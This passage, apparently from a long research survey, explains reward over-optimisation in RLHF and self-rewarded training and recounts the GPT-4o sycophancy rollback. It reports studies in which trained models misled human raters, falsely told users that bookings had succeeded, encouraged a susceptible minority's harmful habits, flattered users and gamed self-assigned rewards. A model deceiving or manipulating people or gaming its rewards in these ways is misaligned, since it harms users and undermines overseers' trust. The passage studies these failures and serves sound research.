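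For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 in best-of-n sampling, then R = d(1 − 0.25d). Gao and colleagues found no good formula for the proxy reward, but it grew roughly in proportion to *d* at larger distances, so this example uses 1.2d.

| d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 | 2.4 |
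| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 | 4.8 |

Gold reward peaks at d = 2 and falls back to zero at d = 4, where the proxy reward is twice what it was at d = 2 and still rising. The last column does not show where a developer should have stopped. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak instead of twice.

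Noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random error, and that both follow bell-shaped distributions. Then the expected gold gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

(variance of gold reward)/(variance of gold reward + variance of error).

If the two variances are equal, half of every proxy gain is real, so the proxy overstates the improvement but gold reward never falls. A fall in gold reward therefore suggests that the relationship between the two scores has changed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, so the proxy scores length highly even beyond the point where extra words help.

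Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons gave no benefit, unlike using four times as many. A larger chat model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its performance peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

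A KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence from the starting model, runs with and without the penalty reached the same gold reward, but runs with it had a higher proxy reward, so the gap between the two scores was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so one KL limit cannot serve as a safe level for both methods.

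### Direct preference methods

Some later methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best known of them, adjusts the chat model so that the preferred answer in each comparison becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. The models had 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged whether each model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

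The win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With a weak limit on KL divergence, most runs performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in *d* fitted them about as well.

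Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy in ranking the preference pairs showed a clear relationship with the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues use a tiny example dataset to explain how this can happen. One rater prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated answer C. The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. A model that writes each half the time has the minimum loss, but so does a model that nearly always writes C, as long as A and B remain equally unlikely. Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible answers, so a model can have a low loss and still often write answers that no one has compared.

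### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat optimisation as choosing among answers whose true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, guided only by *M* comparisons and with a KL divergence of at most *K*. Leaving aside a factor for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, the largest possible gain is about

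σ · √(2 · min(K, ln M)).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the ceiling. Once *K* exceeds ln M, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation. With 300,000 comparisons, ln M is only 12.6. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 40%, so collecting more labels makes strong optimisation safer only slowly.

Aouad and colleagues checked the formula using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. The peak gold reward closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2% for the square root, but the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. The researchers selected or reweighted answers that a fixed chat model had already written. They did not train the chat model, use human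 preferences or collect new comparisons as the answers changed.

### Refitting the reward model on new answers

Developers usually do collect new comparisons, and Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit from their own curve. Suppose that training covers the total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds with a new reward model for each, and that every round follows the same curve. Adding up the rounds gives

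R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

so the gain over a single round is βd·ln k. The second round adds 0.69βd, but the fourth adds only 0.29βd.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter chat model, using preferences from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons of the latest chat model's answers to 1,000 prompts.

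The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero at KL divergences beyond about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at those divergences as long as each round restarted from the original chat model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, partly because it gave the proxy more data. But proxies fitted only to the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round's proxy, which had the same amount of data, so newer comparisons helped even without a larger dataset.

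The starting point mattered as much. When each round continued from the previous round's chat model, the damage carried over, and average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Prolonged optimisation had lowered the model's entropy, so its outputs varied too little for the better reward model to improve it. Restarting from the original chat model avoided this but discarded whatever the earlier rounds had gained. Even the best combination left slight over-optimisation after four rounds.

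Fresh labels fix much of the problem when they come from a trusted source. The labels in these simulations are always trustworthy because the gold model defines which answers are good. Human raters, by contrast, can be hurried, tired or persuaded that a wrong answer is right. Gao and colleagues name this reliance on a gold model as the main limitation of their work, since human labels can differ from what people actually want. If an answer exploits a weakness in the raters, their new ratings will also be high. Fresh labels also help little if their source isn't independent of the model, as with a majority vote among the model's own answers.

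### Where preference models and people disagree

Researchers can find such weaknesses by comparing the choices of reward models and people between answers that differ in a single respect. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make answers longer, more structured (for instance, with lists), heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models.

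The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. People slightly disliked these features overall, so the reward models' preference for them was not merely an exaggeration of human taste.

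The results differ a great deal by feature, though. Preference models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Disagreement between models and people was lowest for this feature, at roughly 15%. Reward models favoured the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, yet they still disagreed with people on about 41% of the individual flattery pairs. Chatbots acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred flattery in about 75% to 85% of pairs, against about 50% for people.

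The human comparisons used to train the reward models partly explain this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, perhaps because jargon often came with other qualities they liked. A reward model can learn this slight preference and apply it even when the jargon adds nothing. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in preference data can pass through the reward model into the trained chatbot's behaviour.

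Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about four or five points for structure and flattery, which the reward models had not overvalued to begin with. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the original biases or their correction. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that such repairs fix only the problems the designer has thought of.

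### Raters who approve wrong answers

These pairs show errors in how reward models predict human preferences. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether optimisation can also mislead people. They used two tasks with known correct answers so they could measure approval and correctness separately. In the first, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. In the second, it wrote a short program.

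For the questions, the researchers trained against two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to general votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed its two simplest tests. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

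| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the second row it fell by 1.8 points, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) calls this drop, together with the 9.4-point rise in approval, a "performance illusion". After training, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. In a control run that rewarded correctness, correctness improved and wrong answers misled raters far less often.

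In the question task, raters had three minutes per question, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read. Even before training, they were wrong more than 40% of the time when choosing between two answers, and in the first row they did worse than chance after it. Persuasion doesn't explain all of the increase in errors, because if correctness stayed exactly the same, the figures imply that nearly a third of the extra errors were correct answers that raters rejected.

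A more serious objection concerns the training itself. After reviewing the code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) concluded in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may account for much of the result, because the bugs made the setup unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. According to a reader's comment on the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen maintains that the setup was realistic.

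The human judgements still show that approval can rise without a rise in correctness, since the raters approved more wrong answers from the trained models. But these judgements are now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead the people who give it.

### Feedback from susceptible users

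Users often reveal a good deal about themselves to a chatbot before they press a thumbs-up button, whereas paid raters usually reveal little. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when developers train on feedback from users. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot already trained to be safe, which talked with users simulated by other language models. Each round of training made upvoted replies more likely and downvoted ones less likely, and the next round used the updated chatbot.

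In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Replies that reported the error received poor ratings, and after training the chatbot often told users that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a harmful habit and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging the habit and even giving advice on how to go about it. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour. Lambert cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o as an example of extreme sycophancy in a real product.

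Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug abuse, so Williams and colleagues also ran the harmful-habit setting with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot encouraged these users' harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In the earlier theory of user selection, a model that gives everyone the same output drifts towards the majority's taste. A chatbot that can tell users apart can raise its average rating further by treating each group differently, and the harm can then fall on a minority.

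If 2% of users were susceptible and all of them went from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up, overall approval would rise by just two percentage points, and the rise would look like an improvement. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little effect even when all users were susceptible, and no effect when only 2% were.

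Two attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to each round improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the false claims of success. But the chatbot then began to discourage users from booking at all, for example by questioning whether they should travel in such weather, and the filter was less likely to catch this.

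The researchers simulated all the users, choosing both what pleased them and the 2% share who were susceptible. The experiment shows that a model trained on ratings can learn to find and exploit a small susceptible group if one exists, but it does not estimate how many real users would reward a chatbot for harmful advice.

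## Experiments with models that grade their own answers

The simulated users in those experiments were separate from the chatbot they rated. Some training methods instead compute the reward only from the model's own answers. These methods don't need answer keys, so they can train on problems whose answers nobody knows, but the model supplies both the answers and the standard for grading them.

The most common version is majority voting. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, repeat these steps:

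1. Draw 16 maths problems, without their answers.
2. Let the model write 32 solutions to each.
3. Extract the final answer from every solution, leaving out solutions with no readable answer.
4. Treat the most common final answer to each problem as correct.
5. Give each solution a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
6. Update the model once, so that solutions with above-average reward for their problem become more likely.
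7. Start again with the updated model, which now also casts the votes.

If all 32 solutions to a problem agree, they all have the same reward, so that problem no longer changes the model.

Confidence rewards score a solution by the model's confidence in it, without a vote among several answers. One of them, *self-certainty*, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution, averaged over the tokens of a solution. Others reward low entropy or a high probability for the whole solution. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), entropy rewards carry useful information only if the starting model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and tends to be more confident when it is right.

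### One problem with two possible outcomes

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer to a problem 45% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time, and various other answers 15% of the time. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote. Let each round of training multiply the winner's weight by e (about 2.72) and then rescale the shares so that they add up to 1. After one round, the wrong answer's share is

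0.45e/(0.45e + 0.55) = 0.69,

and the right answer's share has dropped to 0.23. The average reward is the share of solutions that match the vote, so it rises from 0.45 to 0.69.

Now swap the two answers, so that the right one starts at 45% and the wrong one at 40%. The rewards are the same in every round, but now accuracy rises with them:

| Round | Average reward | Accuracy if the wrong answer leads | Accuracy if the right answer leads |
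|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

Across many such problems, the result depends on how often the right answer leads at the start. If it leads on 70% of problems, training raises average accuracy from 0.435 towards 0.70. With these shares, training helps if the right answer leads on more than about 42% of problems. On this account, though, accuracy can never exceed what the starting model would have scored by voting, because each problem ends with whichever answer led at the start.

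In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) derive this behaviour from the KL-penalised objective used in RLHF. With a penalty coefficient of β, each round ideally multiplies the winning answer's weight by e^(1/β), so the table shows the case β = 1. They prove that the model converges to the answer that won the first vote, and that the share of all other answers shrinks geometrically, by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. They analyse confidence rewards in a similar way and conclude that all these methods *sharpen* the starting distribution, making the model surer of what it already tended to answer.

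The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that its share grows with every update. He et al. report experiments that support both assumptions, but the first can fail when two answers have similar shares. With 32 samples, an answer with a 40% share beats one with a 45% share about a third of the time, so the answer that becomes dominant can depend on chance. The second assumption is too weak to prove that the share converges to 1, because a share can grow with every update and still level off below 1. Convergence to 1 follows directly only if each round of training runs to its optimum, as in the table.

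When one answer has a clear lead, votes are much more reliable. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives a bound for problems where the right answer leads the strongest wrong one by a margin Δ. With K possible answers and G samples, the chance of a wrong vote is at most

(K − 1) · e^(−GΔ²/2).

With three possible answers and a lead of 40 percentage points, the bound is 15% for 32 samples and 1.2% for 64. With a lead of five points, the bound is above 100% at both sizes and therefore uninformative. When a wrong answer leads, more samples also make the vote more likely to select it.

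He and colleagues tested sharpening by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on one problem at a time and rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of 25 problems, the model only became more confident in its first answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on each of three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems from outside those sets. With each set, the model's peak accuracy was about double its accuracy before training. For two of the sets, the peak roughly matched the best accuracy from training with true answers.

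The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy first rose about as fast as it did in training with true answers, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The peak was about three-quarters of the final accuracy from training with true answers. As accuracy fell, the self-assigned reward rose sharply to nearly its maximum, and the KL divergence from the starting model also rose sharply. By the end, the model was writing essentially random tokens followed by the same template answer, almost regardless of the question. Training on MATH, an easier set, also collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

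A model that always gives the same answer earns the full reward, because its solutions always agree. In performative prediction, such a model is called performatively stable, because no other model would get a higher reward from the votes that this model produces. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every maths problem.

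Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, later observed this in Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model that they trained on science questions. The model improved temporarily, then collapsed sometime after 500 steps. They print two solutions from step 846 in which the reasoning reaches the correct result, 68.4 grams in one and a formula in the other, but both give 0 as the final answer and receive the full reward of 1. Only the models specialised in mathematics improved under majority voting.

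Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Don't Peek at the Answer* when they trained several models with self-assigned rewards. Accuracy often rose early and then dropped sharply, while the answers became so uniform that a model gave the same final answer to entire batches of problems.

He and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO, after tuning the settings for each one separately. How the model failed depended on what the reward measured:

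| Reward for a solution | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole solution | Solutions became too short |
| Low average entropy of the next-token probabilities | Repetitive text |
| High average log probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |

The probability of a whole solution is the product of its token probabilities, which favours short text. If every token has a probability of 90%, a solution of 10 tokens has a probability of 35%, but one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.003%. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but repeated phrases raise the average because they are easy to predict.

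He and colleagues found that nearly all the settings they tried eventually led to a decline. Even when they combined the most stable settings, majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They interpret this as a sign of a fundamental limit. But the timing varies a lot with the model and the settings. For example, self-certainty was among the slowest to fail in He and colleagues' comparison, while Rahman and colleagues saw it collapse in every setting they tested.

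### Why wrong votes can still help

*CoRE* (2026) reports that majority voting raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of models and benchmarks. Each model trained on the unlabelled test questions themselves, a practice called *test-time training*. This worked partly because a wrong vote can still grade most solutions correctly. Suppose 20% of solutions give the most common answer, which is wrong, 5% give the right answer, and the other 75% are spread across many other wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the 20% and wrongly gives 0 to the 5%, but it correctly gives 0 to the 75%.

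Some gains are also too large for sharpening to explain. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a test-time run in which a model's majority-vote accuracy rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. If the model had only settled on the answer that led at the start for each problem, its majority-vote accuracy could not have risen.

Their explanation is that each update combines the effects of many problems. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong vote hardly affects the output on its own problem. If the errors on different problems push the model in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out. The correct votes push it in a shared direction, so their effects add up.

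Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of updates from votes and from true answers on five models. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two directions matched within measurement error. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base had 76 problems on which the vote was wrong but some solutions were right. They estimated that the update from votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

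They then corrupted true labels to see which errors matter. Flipping 20% at random left the cosine between the expected update and the true one at about 1, meaning the two had nearly the same direction. Flipping the same share by a rule based on solution length lowered the cosine to 0.29. A large number of unrelated errors can therefore do less harm than a smaller number that follow a pattern.

However, Wilson and colleagues followed these training runs for only about 20 steps and did not analyse a sharp rise in entropy that began after step 15 in the run with votes. By step 20, training with true answers had already raised majority-vote accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on votes. The researchers' account explains the early gains well but doesn't explain how a run collapses.

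### How one answer takes over

Sharpening predicts a confident answer to each problem, but not the same answer to every problem. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the difference with a model of many yes-or-no problems, half leaning towards yes and half towards no. Each problem has its own parameter, and a shared parameter shifts every answer in the same direction with strength λ.

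With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared one collects signal from all of them. At first the yes and no pushes on it nearly cancel, but chance leaves a small imbalance, δ. A slight shift towards yes makes more votes come out as yes, which shifts the model further. This feedback works only while problems are still undecided. If the model votes with three samples, that means the leading answer has a share below 79%. In a larger set, each problem takes longer to settle, so the imbalance has more time to grow. Collapse begins at about

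N = ln(1/δ)/(λ²G)

problems, where G is larger for less confident starting models. For example, suppose δ is 0.01, λ is 0.1, and each leading answer starts with a 62% share, which makes G about 0.51. The threshold is then about 900 problems. Doubling λ lowers it to about 225.

Ding tested the idea on a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and putting it back caused collapse again. But in forecasting individual runs, the formula was right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse. The test therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't give a usable limit on the number of problems.

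Other experiments fit this explanation. Ye and colleagues updated the model using only the tokens of its reasoning, not those of the final answer, and gave partial credit for less common answers. None of their runs with this method collapsed, and across nine benchmarks it came within a percentage point of training with true answers on all three models. The method blocks the easiest shortcut, but the model could still learn reasoning that steers every problem towards one answer.

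Fixed labels also help. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote once on every problem, then trained on those labels without updating them. Training was much more stable than with continually updated votes, and accuracy was comparable. Many of the labels were wrong, but they differed from problem to problem, so a model that drifted towards answering 0 to everything would have lost reward.

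Rahman and colleagues went further and replaced true labels with the model's own most common wrong answers. On maths and science, Qwen models kept improving with up to 70% of labels wrong. This shows that a fixed set of labels can be very inaccurate and still useful, though it isn't a direct comparison with voting because the other labels were true. Fixed labels may still be less useful than fresh ones. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from a frozen starting model delivered much less of the true update than fresh votes did, even though they were nearly as accurate.

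### Small datasets and the starting model

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on between 32 and 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more consistently collapsed. Repeats with three random seeds at the three smallest sizes gave the same result. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model soon gives the same answer each time it tries a problem from a small set, so training stops changing it, whereas a large set keeps supplying problems on which its answers still vary.

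Stability doesn't mean the answers are right. Another experiment by He and colleagues used 32 problems on which nearly all the starting votes were wrong. After 100 steps, every vote was wrong and agreement was still rising, yet accuracy on two outside benchmarks improved. The improvement is hard to explain if training on a problem affects only the answers to that problem, but it fits the account by Wilson and colleagues.

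Small sets are not always safe, though. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The share of solutions that gave the most common answer approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. The model was small and its most common answers were almost always wrong from the start, so it probably had little accuracy to lose. Still, near-perfect agreement on a small set can mean that the model has settled on wrong answers.

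The starting model affects how long training can continue before it collapses. He et al. propose using that length as a quick test of which models are worth training with true answers. They count the steps until fewer than 1% of the self-assigned rewards match the rewards that true answers would give. Across seven models, this count correlated strongly with later gains from training on true answers, and measuring it took less than a fifth as many tokens as that training.

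But the seven counts form two clusters, with three models collapsing at 14 to 22 steps and four at 112 to 195, so a broad difference between two kinds of model could produce much of the correlation. He and colleagues also say that the test needs no true answers, but their own definition requires them because it compares self-assigned rewards with true ones. Using some other sign of collapse might remove that requirement, but they report results only for this definition.

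### A model as its own judge

A model can also grade a solution by reading it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base solve grade-school maths problems, then asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with true answers.

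With longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and either gave empty assurances that the answer had to be correct or repeated the answer many times. Averaging the model's judgements with those of three frozen models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the frozen models shared a weakness and the model found patterns that most of the judges accepted.

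Rentschler and Roberts then showed the judge the true answer for a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer run when the judge saw true answers for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it saw them for 1%.

The logarithm may help explain why so few true answers have such a large effect. Suppose the judge gives honest solutions a 90% probability of "Yes", and gives persuasive wrong solutions 99% when the true answer is hidden and 0.1% when it is shown. Compared with honest solutions, the wrong ones gain 0.095 when the true answer is hidden and lose 6.8 when it is shown. If the judge is shown the true answer for 10% of problems, the wrong solutions lose an average of 0.59 per problem. At 1%, they still gain an average of 0.03. These probabilities are invented, but the results match the pattern in the experiment, where 10% worked better than 1%.

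The result comes from one model on easy problems, with answers graded by a model judge rather than a majority vote. Harder tasks could need a quite different share.

### Signs that also appear in healthy training

Rising agreement does not by itself show that a run is failing, because a model's solutions also agree more when more of them are right. Wilson and colleagues measured agreement in two runs on the same problems, one trained on votes and the other on true answers. Agreement rose almost as fast in the run trained on true answers. The gap between agreement and accuracy differed more clearly, growing from 0.09 to 0.15 in the run trained on votes but staying between 0.09 and 0.10 in the other. However, computing that gap requires an answer key.

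Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, found a larger difference when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME problems. Agreement climbed much faster with votes than with true answers. It soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off around step 125. Final accuracy was 22% with votes and 63% with true answers, although the 63% probably reflects some memorisation, since the model was tested on its training problems. Fast-rising agreement may therefore be a useful clue, but a developer without true answers can't train on them to get a run for comparison.

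KL divergence has the same limitation, because any successful training moves a model away from its starting point. In He and colleagues' experiments, the stable run with 32 problems reached a KL divergence of 0.057, and the collapsing run with 512 problems reached only about twice that, so no obvious threshold separates the two. A sudden jump like the one Shafayat and colleagues saw is more suspicious, but it came just as accuracy began to fall, so it gave no advance warning.

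Entropy can move in either direction. In a study by He and colleagues, it fell faster when models trained on votes than when they trained on true answers. But in a study by Shafayat and colleagues, the collapsed model wrote nearly random text before its template answer, so an alarm for low entropy might not have gone off.

A more specific check is to count the different final answers the model gives across a batch of unrelated problems. Ye and colleagues found that this number fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed. Healthy training should not make those answers identical, and the count needs no answer key. It detects a model that repeats one answer across problems, but not one that confidently gives a different wrong answer to each.

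### Rewards from proofs and running code

A proof checker or a program's tests can also provide a reward without human labels, but their standard for a correct answer doesn't depend on what the model tends to answer. If every solution to a programming task contains the same bug, the solutions agree with each other, but a test that exercises the bug still fails all of them. He and colleagues argue that such rewards can support much longer training because a compiler or a proof checker stays just as reliable when the model changes.

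Their own experiment gives only limited support for this. They trained two models on puzzles in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions take some searching to find but only simple arithmetic to check. The reward came from the model's own judgement of its solutions, and a program that could check them exactly was used only for comparison. The judgements became less accurate at around step 200 and then recovered, while the true accuracy of the solutions kept rising. This suggests that a model can grade itself more safely when checking is easy. But the experiment didn't test rewards from an independent checker, and the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts saw came only after much longer training.

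An independent checker can also be wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer but also some incorrect ones, such as code that passes the available tests and fails on other inputs. Suppose the checker at first accepts half of a model's answers, and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 70%, but 40% of those are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.50 to 0.70, while the share of correct answers has fallen from 45% to 42%.

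Moya and colleagues prove that developers cannot tell from the training record whether the answers the checker accepted were correct, even if they save every answer, reward and parameter. The record would be the same if all the accepted answers had been correct. In an experiment with a language model, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell. Using true labels for some of the accepted answers to correct the training reversed the decline.

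## Records from deployed chatbots

Most requests people make to a chatbot have no answer that a program could check, even roughly. Companies that run chatbots rely on ratings, usage figures and the impressions of their own staff, and some of these feed back into training. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which this went wrong, and researchers at Meta have described a third. Each company wrote about itself and chose which figures to release, so the accounts show what can go wrong better than they show how often it does.

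### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI updated it every few months, combining many small changes that it had first tested separately. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Earlier versions had written those answers, so ratings of their output helped shape the next version.

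The update did well on nearly every check. Offline evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gave a small share of users the new model and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Drawing on interviews with employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in these tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

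OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. The only bad sign came from some of these staff, who said this model felt slightly off and were mostly worried about its tone. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement, although its published guidelines discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI gave the good metrics more weight than a few people's impressions and released the model.

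The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

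The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates, not just the latest. The A/B tests compared HH with a model that already flattered its users, so they could measure at most how much flattery HH added.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift, but it has not published a comparison with a model trained without them. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, also suspects that the new reward was too easy to over-optimise. He quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes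 a prompt also rates the answer. That is plausible, since people who ask about their own plans have a stake in the reply, but the April update doesn't test it.

Lambert also raises the possibility that the withdrawn model was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. Nothing OpenAI has published rules this out. If it is true, the good scores were accurate for most conversations but a poor guide to the ones that mattered most. The episode shows that favourable scores can accompany a worse model, but it involved a single update that lasted a few days, so it is not evidence of drift over many generations.

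In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. The fuller account of 2 May added these commitments:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good
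- make sycophancy tests part of the release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first
- improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

Neither statement promises to stop using the ratings as a reward.

### Goblins, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

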